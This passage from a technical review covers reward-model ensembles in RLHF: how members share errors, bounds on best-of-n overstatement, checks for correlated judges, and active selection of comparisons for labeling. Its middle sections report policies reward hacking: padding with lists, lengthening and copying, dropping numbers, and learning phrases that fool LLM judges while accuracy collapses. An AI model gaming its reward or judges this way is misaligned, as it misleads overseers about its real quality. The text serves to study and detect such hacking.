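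*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that a developer can't find the members' shared error from their scores alone. Each score is the response's true quality plus that member's error. If we assume that long answers are two points better than we thought, and that every member's error on them is two points lower, all the scores stay the same. The same argument applies to any other feature of the responses. The scores therefore can't show whether long answers are better or all the members overrate them. Only outside evidence, such as new human judgments, can settle that.

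### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters that an ensemble's members usually start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

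With these they could build two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members come from one pretrained model, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a different pretrained model.

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons, while those for news learned from examples labeled by whether one text follows from another.

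Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On TL;DR, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different responses. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Reward models built from the same pretrained model also overrate some of the same responses. With best-of-64 on TL;DR, the largest reward models gave the summaries they selected an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretrained model gave those summaries 2.63, and those from different pretrained models gave them 2.35. A check using a model with the same pretraining would therefore have found less than half of the overstatement found by using models with different pretraining.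 In the split-data check that Anthropic's researchers used, both reward models started from models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the check may have understated the problem.

The next table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the initial policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles here use the mean score, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for the assistant task.

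| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

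On TL;DR with the largest models, a fine-tuning ensemble added 2 points and a pretraining ensemble added 4.7. An ensemble of five pretrained models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as a single model with 3 billion. Combining the scores more cautiously made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it.

In reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, roughly to convergence. These are the scores from the larger T5 model on the assistant task, using the smallest reward models and the mean for both ensembles:

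| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble allowed a weaker penalty and reached a higher peak score, but its score still fell when the penalty became too weak. With the larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles' scores did not fall at any penalty tested.

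That result is probably too favorable, because the T5 model used as the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge policies trained with the largest reward models. It also generally ranked policies trained with ensembles above those trained with single reward models, but its win rates fell more often than T5's as KL grew.

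### Reward hacks that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles gave only small gains on that task.

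The TL;DR labels slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, but optimization increased length and copying far beyond anything in the data. The researchers found no preference for lists in the labels.

These statistics show that separately pretrained reward models can extrapolate in the same direction where they have no labels, which leaves little disagreement to penalize. They don't prove that people would like the new responses less. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. They suspect that dropout has the same weakness.

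They concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, whereas Coste and colleagues reported almost no overoptimization once they added a small KL penalty. One difference is that Coste and colleagues flipped gold labels at random. Random flips don't push every member toward the same wrong answer, but a habit that human labelers share can push them all that way.

Training length may also matter, since Eisenstein's team trained for 20,000 steps. But the earlier result held up when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps, so length is probably not the main explanation. Inspecting the outputs seems more important, because a gold score can keep rising while half the answers turn into lists, especially if the gold model also scores lists too highly.

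### What search can exploit

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, from August 2026, works out what shared error costs a developer who uses best-of-n. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error, from the formula above. If the errors are light-tailed and average zero across the policy's responses, the expected overstatement of the chosen response's quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

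The chosen response is also, on average, at most twice this far below the best of the n candidates.

Suppose a single member's errors have a standard deviation of one point and n is 1,000. The limit on overstatement is 3.7 points for a single reward model and 1.7 for five members with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, five members lower the limit only to 3.1. The developer could still raise n to about 26,000 before the limit returned to 3.7, which would increase the KL divergence from 5.9 to 9.2 nats. At a correlation of 0.9, n could rise only to about 1,800.

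The limit is more useful for comparing ensembles than for predicting results. In the paper's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss relative to the best candidate never exceeded 12%. The theorem also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found. Reinforcement learning can easily break that condition by moving the policy toward responses that all the members overrate.

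In the main experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each math problem, and five reward models from three model families scored them. The researchers tried all 31 possible ensembles and checked whether the answers they chose were correct. On 120 test problems, the five-member ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. No other way of combining scores was clearly better than the mean. Only about 3% of the sampled answers were correct, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between the methods.

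The paper also shows how to turn measured errors into a guarantee for a particular ensemble. With 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was too loose to be informative. The researchers estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs, which is as many as some entire preference datasets contain.

### Choosing members that err differently

The covariance analysis supports choosing members by how their errors correlate on the policy's own responses, rather than just adding more members. Adding a near-duplicate can make an ensemble worse. Suppose two members have equally large, uncorrelated errors. Their average has 50% of the error variance of a single member. If the developer adds a third member with equally large errors that correlate at 0.8 with the first member's and not at all with the second's, the variance of the plain average rises slightly, to 51%. Giving the two similar members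 less weight lowers it to 47%, but this requires a reliable estimate of the correlations.

Few developers can pretrain five models, so a more practical way to add variety is to start from different openly available ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that the starting model can matter even when the labels are identical. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two open model families, on the same comparisons, then used them to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma ones favored words about love and relationships. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove this difference, and even then, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from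 both. The choice of starting model therefore matters most to developers with few labels.

Models from different families still share many errors. The clearest measurements come from language models used as judges, which choose between answers without being trained on a developer's labels. Researchers often convert the average error correlation ρ among k judges into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative, k/(1 + (k−1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

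*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that strong judges can share more of their errors than weak ones. Three frontier models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small one averaged only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so having different errors isn't enough reason to add a much weaker member.

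Even an ensemble of different models can fail when a policy is optimized against it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy on math problems, using the average judgment of four language models from different families as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, as it had with a single judge, because the policy learned phrases that most of the judges accepted. One of the four judges was the policy itself, so they were not fully independent of it. In a run with a single judge, giving that judge the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. A small amount of trusted information may prevent this failure better than several extra judges.

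### Checks to run

The most direct check is to record, for each held-out human comparison, whether each member prefers the response that the labeler rejected, and then calculate how these errors correlate between members. If two members are each wrong on 30% of comparisons and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 9%. If both are wrong on 20%, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.52. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the correlation for each pair of members is roughly 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.6.

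Noisy labels can make this correlation look too high, because accurate members will all disagree with a mistaken label. Suppose two members are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, the members' errors will appear correlated at 0.53. The effect is much smaller for weak members, and Hossain and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among judges that were right less than two-thirds of the time. But label noise could explain part of the high correlation among their frontier judges.

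*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a correction for numerical scores that uses two measures of quality. The developer calculates one member's errors from the first measure and the other's from the second, so independent noise in the measures cancels out. When the data are comparisons, two labelers can judge each pair separately, and the developer can check one member against each labeler. This removes the effect of independent labeling mistakes, but not of a bias that both labelers share.

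It also helps to look at the correlation between each pair of members, not only the average. In one test that Hossain and colleagues constructed, the average correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but the majority's decisions became less reliable because the errors were concentrated in a group of judges.

Error correlations measured on the original comparisons may understate how strongly the members' errors correlate on responses the policy writes later. Some of the labels should therefore cover responses that score highly after optimization, for example by comparing best-of-n winners with ordinary samples. If people prefer the ordinary sample and every ensemble member prefers the winner, the developer has found a shared error that a disagreement penalty would miss.

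A second check, which needs no new labels, is to sample about five responses to each of a few hundred prompts, have every member rank them, and calculate the average rank correlation between members, both before training and at regular checkpoints. Eisenstein and colleagues did this every 2,000 steps and found that agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between members with different pretraining. Falling agreement means the policy is producing responses whose ranking the labels don't determine, so it is a good time to stop or collect labels. Steady agreement is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the ranking is right or that the members share an error. Including a reward model from another family that wasn't used in training makes a shared error easier to notice.

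The last check compares simple statistics of the policy's outputs with the same statistics for preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Measuring length, the share of answers with lists, the amount of copied text and the share of numbers would have revealed all the hacks described above. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models also value jargon, vagueness and flattery more than people do. With 200 responses, the standard error on a share of 8% is about 2 points, so a rise to 50% would be obvious. If a statistic moves far outside the range in the data, the developer can have people compare a few dozen pairs of responses that differ mainly in that feature to see whether the change is an improvement.

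## Choosing which comparisons to send to labelers

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can also help a developer decide which new labels to buy. But several well-known acquisition rules don't use disagreement, and some prioritize exactly the pairs that others avoid.

### The querying loop

Active querying repeats the same steps until the labeling budget runs out:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and collect candidate responses to each.
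2. Score the possible pairs with an acquisition rule.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to labelers.
4. Update the reward model or the policy with the new labels.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used 32 prompts per round and sampled 100 responses to each. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and the rule picked one pair per prompt. Scoring that many pairs takes little compute because each ensemble member scores each response only once. The ten members were small networks that shared the features of one frozen language model. As in most of this research, a larger reward model provided the labels instead of people.

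Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used 64 prompts per round, 16 responses per prompt and an ensemble of 100 members. The ensemble added less than 5% to the size of a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Each member combines a small, fixed random network with a second network that learns from the labels. The second network can correct for the random one where there are labels, but the random part remains elsewhere, so the members continue to disagree there.

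### Pool, prompts and batch size

The simplest source of candidates is a fixed pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, select from a list of prompts that already have two responses each, so they can compute the features of every pair once and reuse them. But the pool becomes outdated as the policy changes.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, instead generate new responses from the latest policy in every round. Fresh responses can improve training even if the developer picks pairs at random, so a fair test of an acquisition rule compares it with random selection from the same fresh candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes that comparison and questions how much selection adds when the candidates come from a strong current policy. A third source is a mix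 of models. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models. These candidates vary widely in quality, but the developer has to generate 30 responses for every label.

The developer also decides whether to select prompts, responses or both. Asghari and colleagues select only the responses and label one pair for every prompt. Das and colleagues select the prompt and both responses together. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) gives theoretical guarantees for a rule that picks the prompt whose best achievable result is most uncertain, then compares a promising response with a random one. Das and colleagues object that labelers will nearly always prefer the promising response, so the label reveals little. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human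 Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm decides whether each pair needs a human label.

With smaller batches, a developer can use more of the earlier labels when choosing each comparison. With 20,000 labels, a developer can update the model about 312 times using batches of 64, but only 20 times using batches of 1,000. Frequent updates take more computing time and may leave labelers waiting. Muldrew and colleagues restart from the original model after each batch and retrain on all the labels so far, which makes sense only if labels cost more than training.

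### Entropy and variance

Suppose five ensemble members each predict the probability that a labeler will prefer the first response in a pair. The table shows their predictions for three pairs:

| | Members' predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Members' average entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
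| Pair 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Predictive entropy measures how hard the label is to predict. For a mean prediction p̄, it is

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p)$$

It is highest when p̄ is one half, so it gives pairs 1 and 2 the same score. But for pair 1, the members all predict a probability near one half, perhaps because the responses are equally good, and they would learn almost nothing from another label. For pair 2, most members make confident predictions that conflict, so a label would show which of them are wrong.

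The variance of the predictions separates the two pairs:

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

Here pᵢ is the prediction of member i. The variance is 0.10 for pair 2 and zero for the others, so this rule picks pair 2. The rule is often called infomax, and both Dwaracherla's and Asghari's teams used it. The arbitrary constants in the members' scores cancel in these predictions, so the developer doesn't need to align the scores first.

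Some researchers have instead averaged the members' separate entropies. This is worse than using the entropy of the mean because it ranks pair 1 above pair 2. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this average measures aleatoric uncertainty and favors the pairs people find hardest to answer. Subtracting the average from the entropy of the mean gives the information gain, which is how much the label is expected to reveal about which member is right. The gain is about 0.22 nats for pair 2 and zero for the other two, so it leads to the same choice as the variance.

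Muldrew and colleagues instead measure the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt. They sample several responses, average −log π(y), and keep the prompts with high entropy. This picks prompts that the policy could answer in many ways, whether or not people would care about the differences.

From those prompts, Muldrew and colleagues select the pairs with the largest gap between the two rewards implied by DPO. This favors pairs like pair 3, which the variance rule would skip. They choose large gaps because DPO weights each training example by the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected. If the model was 95% sure, the weight is 0.95 when the label contradicts it and 0.05 when the label agrees. This makes the rule useful for finding confident mistakes, but if the model is right 95% of the time when it is 95% sure, the average weight is only about 0.10, compared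 with 0.5 for a toss-up. The rule therefore makes most sense early in training, when confident mistakes are common, and they also give this reason for using it.

Ji and colleagues do the reverse in ADPO, their practical method for language models. It collects human labels only when the two implied rewards are close, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. This saves labels on obvious pairs, but it also trains the model on its confident mistakes.

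### Rules that take quality into account

Variance treats all disagreements alike, including disagreements about which of two bad responses is worse. Suppose five members score four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Members' scores |
|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.0, 3.0, 2.0, 3.0 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| C | 1.0, −1.0, 1.0, −1.0, 1.0 |
| D | −1.0, 1.0, −1.0, 1.0, −1.0 |

The variance rule selects C and D, whose predicted choice probability has a variance of 0.14, compared with 0.01 for A and B. But every ensemble member scores C and D below A and B, so a label comparing C and D doesn't help a developer who only wants to find the best response. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is why infomax did well early in their experiments but later fell behind.

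Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each response in proportion to the chance that it is the best. With an ensemble, the developer picks one member at random and takes the response it scores highest. Double Thompson sampling does this twice to get a pair:

$$a = \arg\max_y r_i(y), \qquad b = \arg\max_y r_j(y), \qquad i, j \text{ random}$$

If both draws give the same response, the developer redraws the second member. Dwaracherla and colleagues allowed 30 attempts, then chose the second response at random. In the example, each member's favorite is either A or B, so this rule always compares A with B.

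Comparing two strong responses helps to find the best one, but Melikidze and colleagues argue that it makes poor training data because the difference between them is small and the label is noisy. They propose two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs one random ensemble member's highest-scoring response with another's lowest-scoring one, so in the example it compares A or B with C or D. DeltaUCB gives each response a range of plausible scores, which is the ensemble's mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. It selects the pair with the largest gap between the top of one range and the bottom of the other. With a multiple of one, it picks A and D.

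The best rule for choosing comparisons depends on how the labels will be used. A developer who wants to pick the best of many samples needs to distinguish A from B, while someone fitting a policy directly to the comparisons may learn more from comparing A with D. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model should also rank the weaker responses correctly, which is a reason to have labelers compare C with D.

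### Covering the feature space

Optimal design is an older branch of statistics about choosing measurements before making them. It suits reward models whose score is a weighted sum of the features in the last layer. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of a pair's two responses. The uncertainty about their difference in score is then proportional to

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = cI + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

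The sum runs over the pairs labeled so far. This measure resembles the final-layer uncertainty used to penalize doubtful rewards, but it applies to a pair of responses instead of a single one.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of V, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest u in the pool. Das and colleagues use a greedy method that labels the pair with the largest u, updates V and repeats. In the version they analyze, they also weight each labeled pair by p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability, because a label that was almost certain in advance provides little information about the weights.

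Zhao and Jun object that these criteria consider only how uncertain a score difference is, not whether the uncertainty affects which response wins. Suppose the estimated difference for one pair is 3 points, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.2, give or take 0.8. An optimal design prefers the first pair because its range is wider. But that range runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second range runs from −0.6 to 1.0, and the winner could be either response. Their rule selects the pair with the largest

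$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the developer would label the second.

### How selection goes wrong

A selection rule can waste labels on noise. Selecting pairs by predictive entropy does this most directly, but selecting by remaining uncertainty can too, because it keeps selecting near ties. If one response leads by 1 point, about 20 labels on that pair identify the better response with roughly 95% confidence. If it leads by 0.1 points, the same confidence takes about 1,600 labels, and knowing which response is better would improve the policy very little. A developer can limit the waste by capping the number of labels on similar pairs and by letting labelers mark a tie.

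A batch can fill up with near duplicates, because close copies of an informative pair all score highly until the model learns from the first label. The practical method of Das and colleagues has this problem because it scores the pool once per batch. But V depends only on the features, so the developer could update it after each selection without waiting for labels. Suppose two identical pairs have u = 0.9 and an unrelated pair has u = 0.8. After the developer selects one of the identical pairs and updates V, u for its copy falls to 0.67, so the unrelated pair comes next. For other selection rules, Kaufmann and colleagues describe grouping candidates into clusters and taking one from each, or using determinantal point processes, which give higher probability to batches whose members are less alike.

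Informative pairs can also be hard to judge. Asghari and colleagues give two examples of pairs the variance rule selected. When the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the rule selected "positive" and "Neutral" over two ways of saying "positive". That comparison would be easy to label and useful. For a question about a US order against hoarding gold, it selected two responses that gave the same reason but supported it differently. A labeler would have to read the article and check both explanations. The extra time can cancel out the benefit of needing fewer labels, and tired labelers make more mistakes, so the time per label and how often labelers agree are worth recording separately for selected and random pairs.

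The dataset reflects what one model was uncertain about at the time, so it may be of little use for training a later reward model with different weaknesses. Errors that the whole ensemble shares are a more serious problem, because the variance rule does not favor the comparisons that would reveal them. A developer can reserve part of each batch for random pairs, which may reveal some of these errors. Measuring accuracy also requires a random test set, because accuracy on pairs chosen for difficulty is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

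### What the theory guarantees

Das and colleagues give the strongest theoretical argument against random selection. They construct a set of N prompts with two responses each, in which all prompts but one have the same feature difference. The remaining prompt depends partly on a feature that none of the others reveal. If a developer labels T random prompts and misses that one, the fitted reward model prefers the wrong response to it. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels. A rule based on u would select the unusual prompt within its first two labels.

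However, the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. In this example, the loss is about 11.5 points on the unusual prompt but about 0.0001 points averaged over all prompts. The result is therefore a good argument for active selection when rare failures are serious, such as in medical advice, but it doesn't show that random selection gives poor results on average.

Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on their method's loss on the worst prompt. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. It also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1−p)) that any pair could have. If one response can score 5 points higher than another, κ is about 150. Mehta and colleagues prove a similar 1/√T guarantee under stronger assumptions.

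Ji and colleagues bound the number of labels directly. Their algorithm, APPO, requests a label only when a pair's uncertainty u exceeds a threshold Γ. Each label reduces the uncertainty in one direction of the feature space, and about 1/Γ² labels in that direction bring it below Γ. With d features, the total is about d/Γ². To be sure of choosing the best response, the threshold has to be about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to any prompt and a worse one. Substituting this gives

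$$\text{labels} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The bound doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive, so after enough labels the algorithm can handle new prompts without asking people. But it is far too large to use as a budget. With 1,000 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, it is 100 million labels, and a single prompt with two nearly equal best responses makes it larger still. The developer also has to know Δ in advance or try several values. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover ADPO.

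The guarantee that Zhao and Jun published in February 2026 adapts to the difficulty of the particular pool. The goal is to predict the better response in every pair. The main term in their bound is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\text{allocation}}\ \max_{\text{pairs}}\ \frac{(\text{uncertainty})^2}{(\text{true difference in score})^2}$$

An allocation is the share of labels that each pair receives. Pairs with large differences need few labels even if their uncertainty is high, so the bound is smaller for a pool with mostly clear winners than for one with many close comparisons. No method with the same reliability can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, which is about 2.8 if no true difference exceeds 3 points and about 19 if differences can reach 5.

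For example, suppose a pool has d pairs with unrelated features, and the true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. An optimal design spreads labels equally across all pairs until the hardest one is resolved, which takes about d/ε² labels. The remaining-uncertainty rule stops labeling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

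The algorithm with the general guarantee needs far more labels. With only ten features, the formula for its warm-up phase gives more than 137,000 labels. The algorithm also collects its main set of labels again at the end, because the proof requires the final labels to come from pairs chosen without regard to earlier answers. Zhao and Jun offer the remaining-uncertainty rule as the practical alternative, but they prove its advantage only for the example above.

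All these proofs for specific algorithms assume that people's choices follow a known statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry. The main theorems also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, except those of Mehta and colleagues, which allow more flexible functions. A language model's features change when the developer trains the whole network, so u and the bounds are then no longer justified in the same way. None of the proofs covers later optimizing a policy against the reward model, and Zhao and Jun leave that question open. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether active querying saves labels in practice.

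## How many labels active querying has saved in experiments

Reported label savings from active querying range from none to more than tenfold. The largest come from experiments that also changed something else, such as how often the researchers updated the policy, so a reported saving is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

### Robots, games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games by having people compare video clips one or two seconds long. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and requested labels for the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. They tested this rule by repeating the training with random pairs and the same number of labels, 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per game.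 A program supplied the labels for this test, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

Gleave and Irving judged that active querying improved label efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule for choosing queries a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* is a dissertation that set out to explain these mixed results. It concludes that the advantage over random selection depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and task.

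Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, and the agents learned bizarre behavior. In Pong, some avoided losing points but never scored, which led to extremely long rallies of repeated moves. The timing of the labels therefore mattered as well as which pairs they covered, and several later experiments change both at once.

Contractors in this work took three to five seconds per label, so 5,000 labels cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Needing a third fewer labels would have saved $12. Comparing texts takes much longer, so there is more to gain from choosing the comparisons well.

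Gleave and Irving tested active querying in 2022 with a language model of 417 million parameters and 92,858 comparisons of summaries that people had already labeled. They hid the labels, drew 16 comparisons at random, revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for choosing a comparison: the predicted preference closest to 50–50, Thompson sampling, and the highest variance among ensemble members. Over five random seeds, none of the rules produced models that predicted held-out human choices significantly better than models trained on randomly selected comparisons.

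To find out why, they measured how well the ensemble's disagreement predicted its error. They trained one model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from those predictions. They then ranked comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement and by its actual error. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

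Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. All started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their new final layers and how they weighted the data. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members from disagreeing where they should. Gleave and Irving think the toss-up rule picked too many pairs on which people were split. They also point out that the existing pairs may all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have helped much.

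The experiment could also have missed a modest saving. Even with all 92,858 labels, a model of this size agreed with people on only 62% of comparisons, give or take three points. If accuracy was 58% at 4,096 labels and rose to 62% with the logarithm of the number of labels, a rule that saved a third of the labels would have raised accuracy by about half a point, which five runs could easily miss.

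### Savings reported in 2024

Ji and colleagues reported that ADPO, using about half as many labels, had a higher average score than ordinary DPO on six public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math. ADPO uses the model's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, in place of labels on pairs where the model is confident. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used a public dataset of about 62,000 pairs. They describe the dataset's labels as human preferences, but the labels came from GPT-4's ratings.

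| Method | Labels used | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, partway through the data | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

DPO gained only 0.06 points from its last 26,000 labels, so a developer could have dropped over 40% of the labels without any active method. ADPO's higher score also depends on the pseudo-labels. When Ji and colleagues skipped the confident pairs instead of pseudo-labeling them, the score was slightly below that of DPO with fewer labels, so the selection rule alone did not measurably reduce the number of labels needed.

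Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO beat full DPO by 3.6 points on it but averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five. With a stricter threshold that used only 16,000 labels, the score on grade-school math fell from 27.9 before preference training to 20.4. Relying heavily on pseudo-labels may have reinforced the model's own mistakes.

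*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for selection itself. It used the same human-labeled summaries as Gleave and Irving, and compared its method, BAL-PM, with random selection from the same pool. BAL-PM scores each candidate by adding its expected information gain, estimated by an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, to a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. It updates the bonus after each pick so that a batch of 320 doesn't fill up with similar prompts.

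BAL-PM matched the performance of random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts, a label efficiency of about 1.5. On 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text absent from the selected labels, it needed 68% fewer, a label efficiency of about 3.1. The saving on Reddit posts stayed between 31% and 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with ones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

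Information gain without the bonus did no better than random selection on Reddit posts. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, and it sometimes picked the same prompt more than ten times in one batch. It had many chances to repeat prompts because the pool's 92,000 pairs covered only about 14,000 prompts. A developer with one pair per prompt would have fewer repeats to avoid and might gain less from the bonus.

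BAL-PM also matched a model trained on the full 92,858 comparisons after selecting only 24,000. The 33% figure is a fairer measure of the saving than this nearly fourfold reduction, because the full dataset contains many repeated prompts and random selection might also have matched the full-data model well before using all the comparisons. Neither figure includes the 33,083 labeled comparisons that Melo and colleagues set aside to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Random selection used them too, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but a developer with a budget of 24,000 labels wouldn't have another 33,000 for this purpose.

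They measured log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to people's actual choices. A model scores higher if its predictions are confident when people agree and uncertain when they don't. The researchers did not train a language model against the resulting preference model. To support the measure, they ran a small simulation in which prompts and responses were single numbers. In it, higher log-likelihood went with better best-of-n results.

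Dwaracherla and colleagues tested double Thompson sampling, which compares responses that each have some chance of being the best, on prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. They trained only the reward model and kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. A larger reward model based on Gemini Pro simulated the labeler. To measure response quality, they sampled 100 responses to each new prompt, let the trained reward model pick one, and had the simulated labeler compare it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

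Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels to reach high win rates than passive sampling, in which the language model simply generates two responses. It also beat the variance rule and a rule that favors high-scoring responses without estimating uncertainty. The researchers plotted the number of labels needed at each win rate but gave no single ratio. Asghari and colleagues, whose team shares members with this one, later put the gains in this line of work at two- to fivefold.

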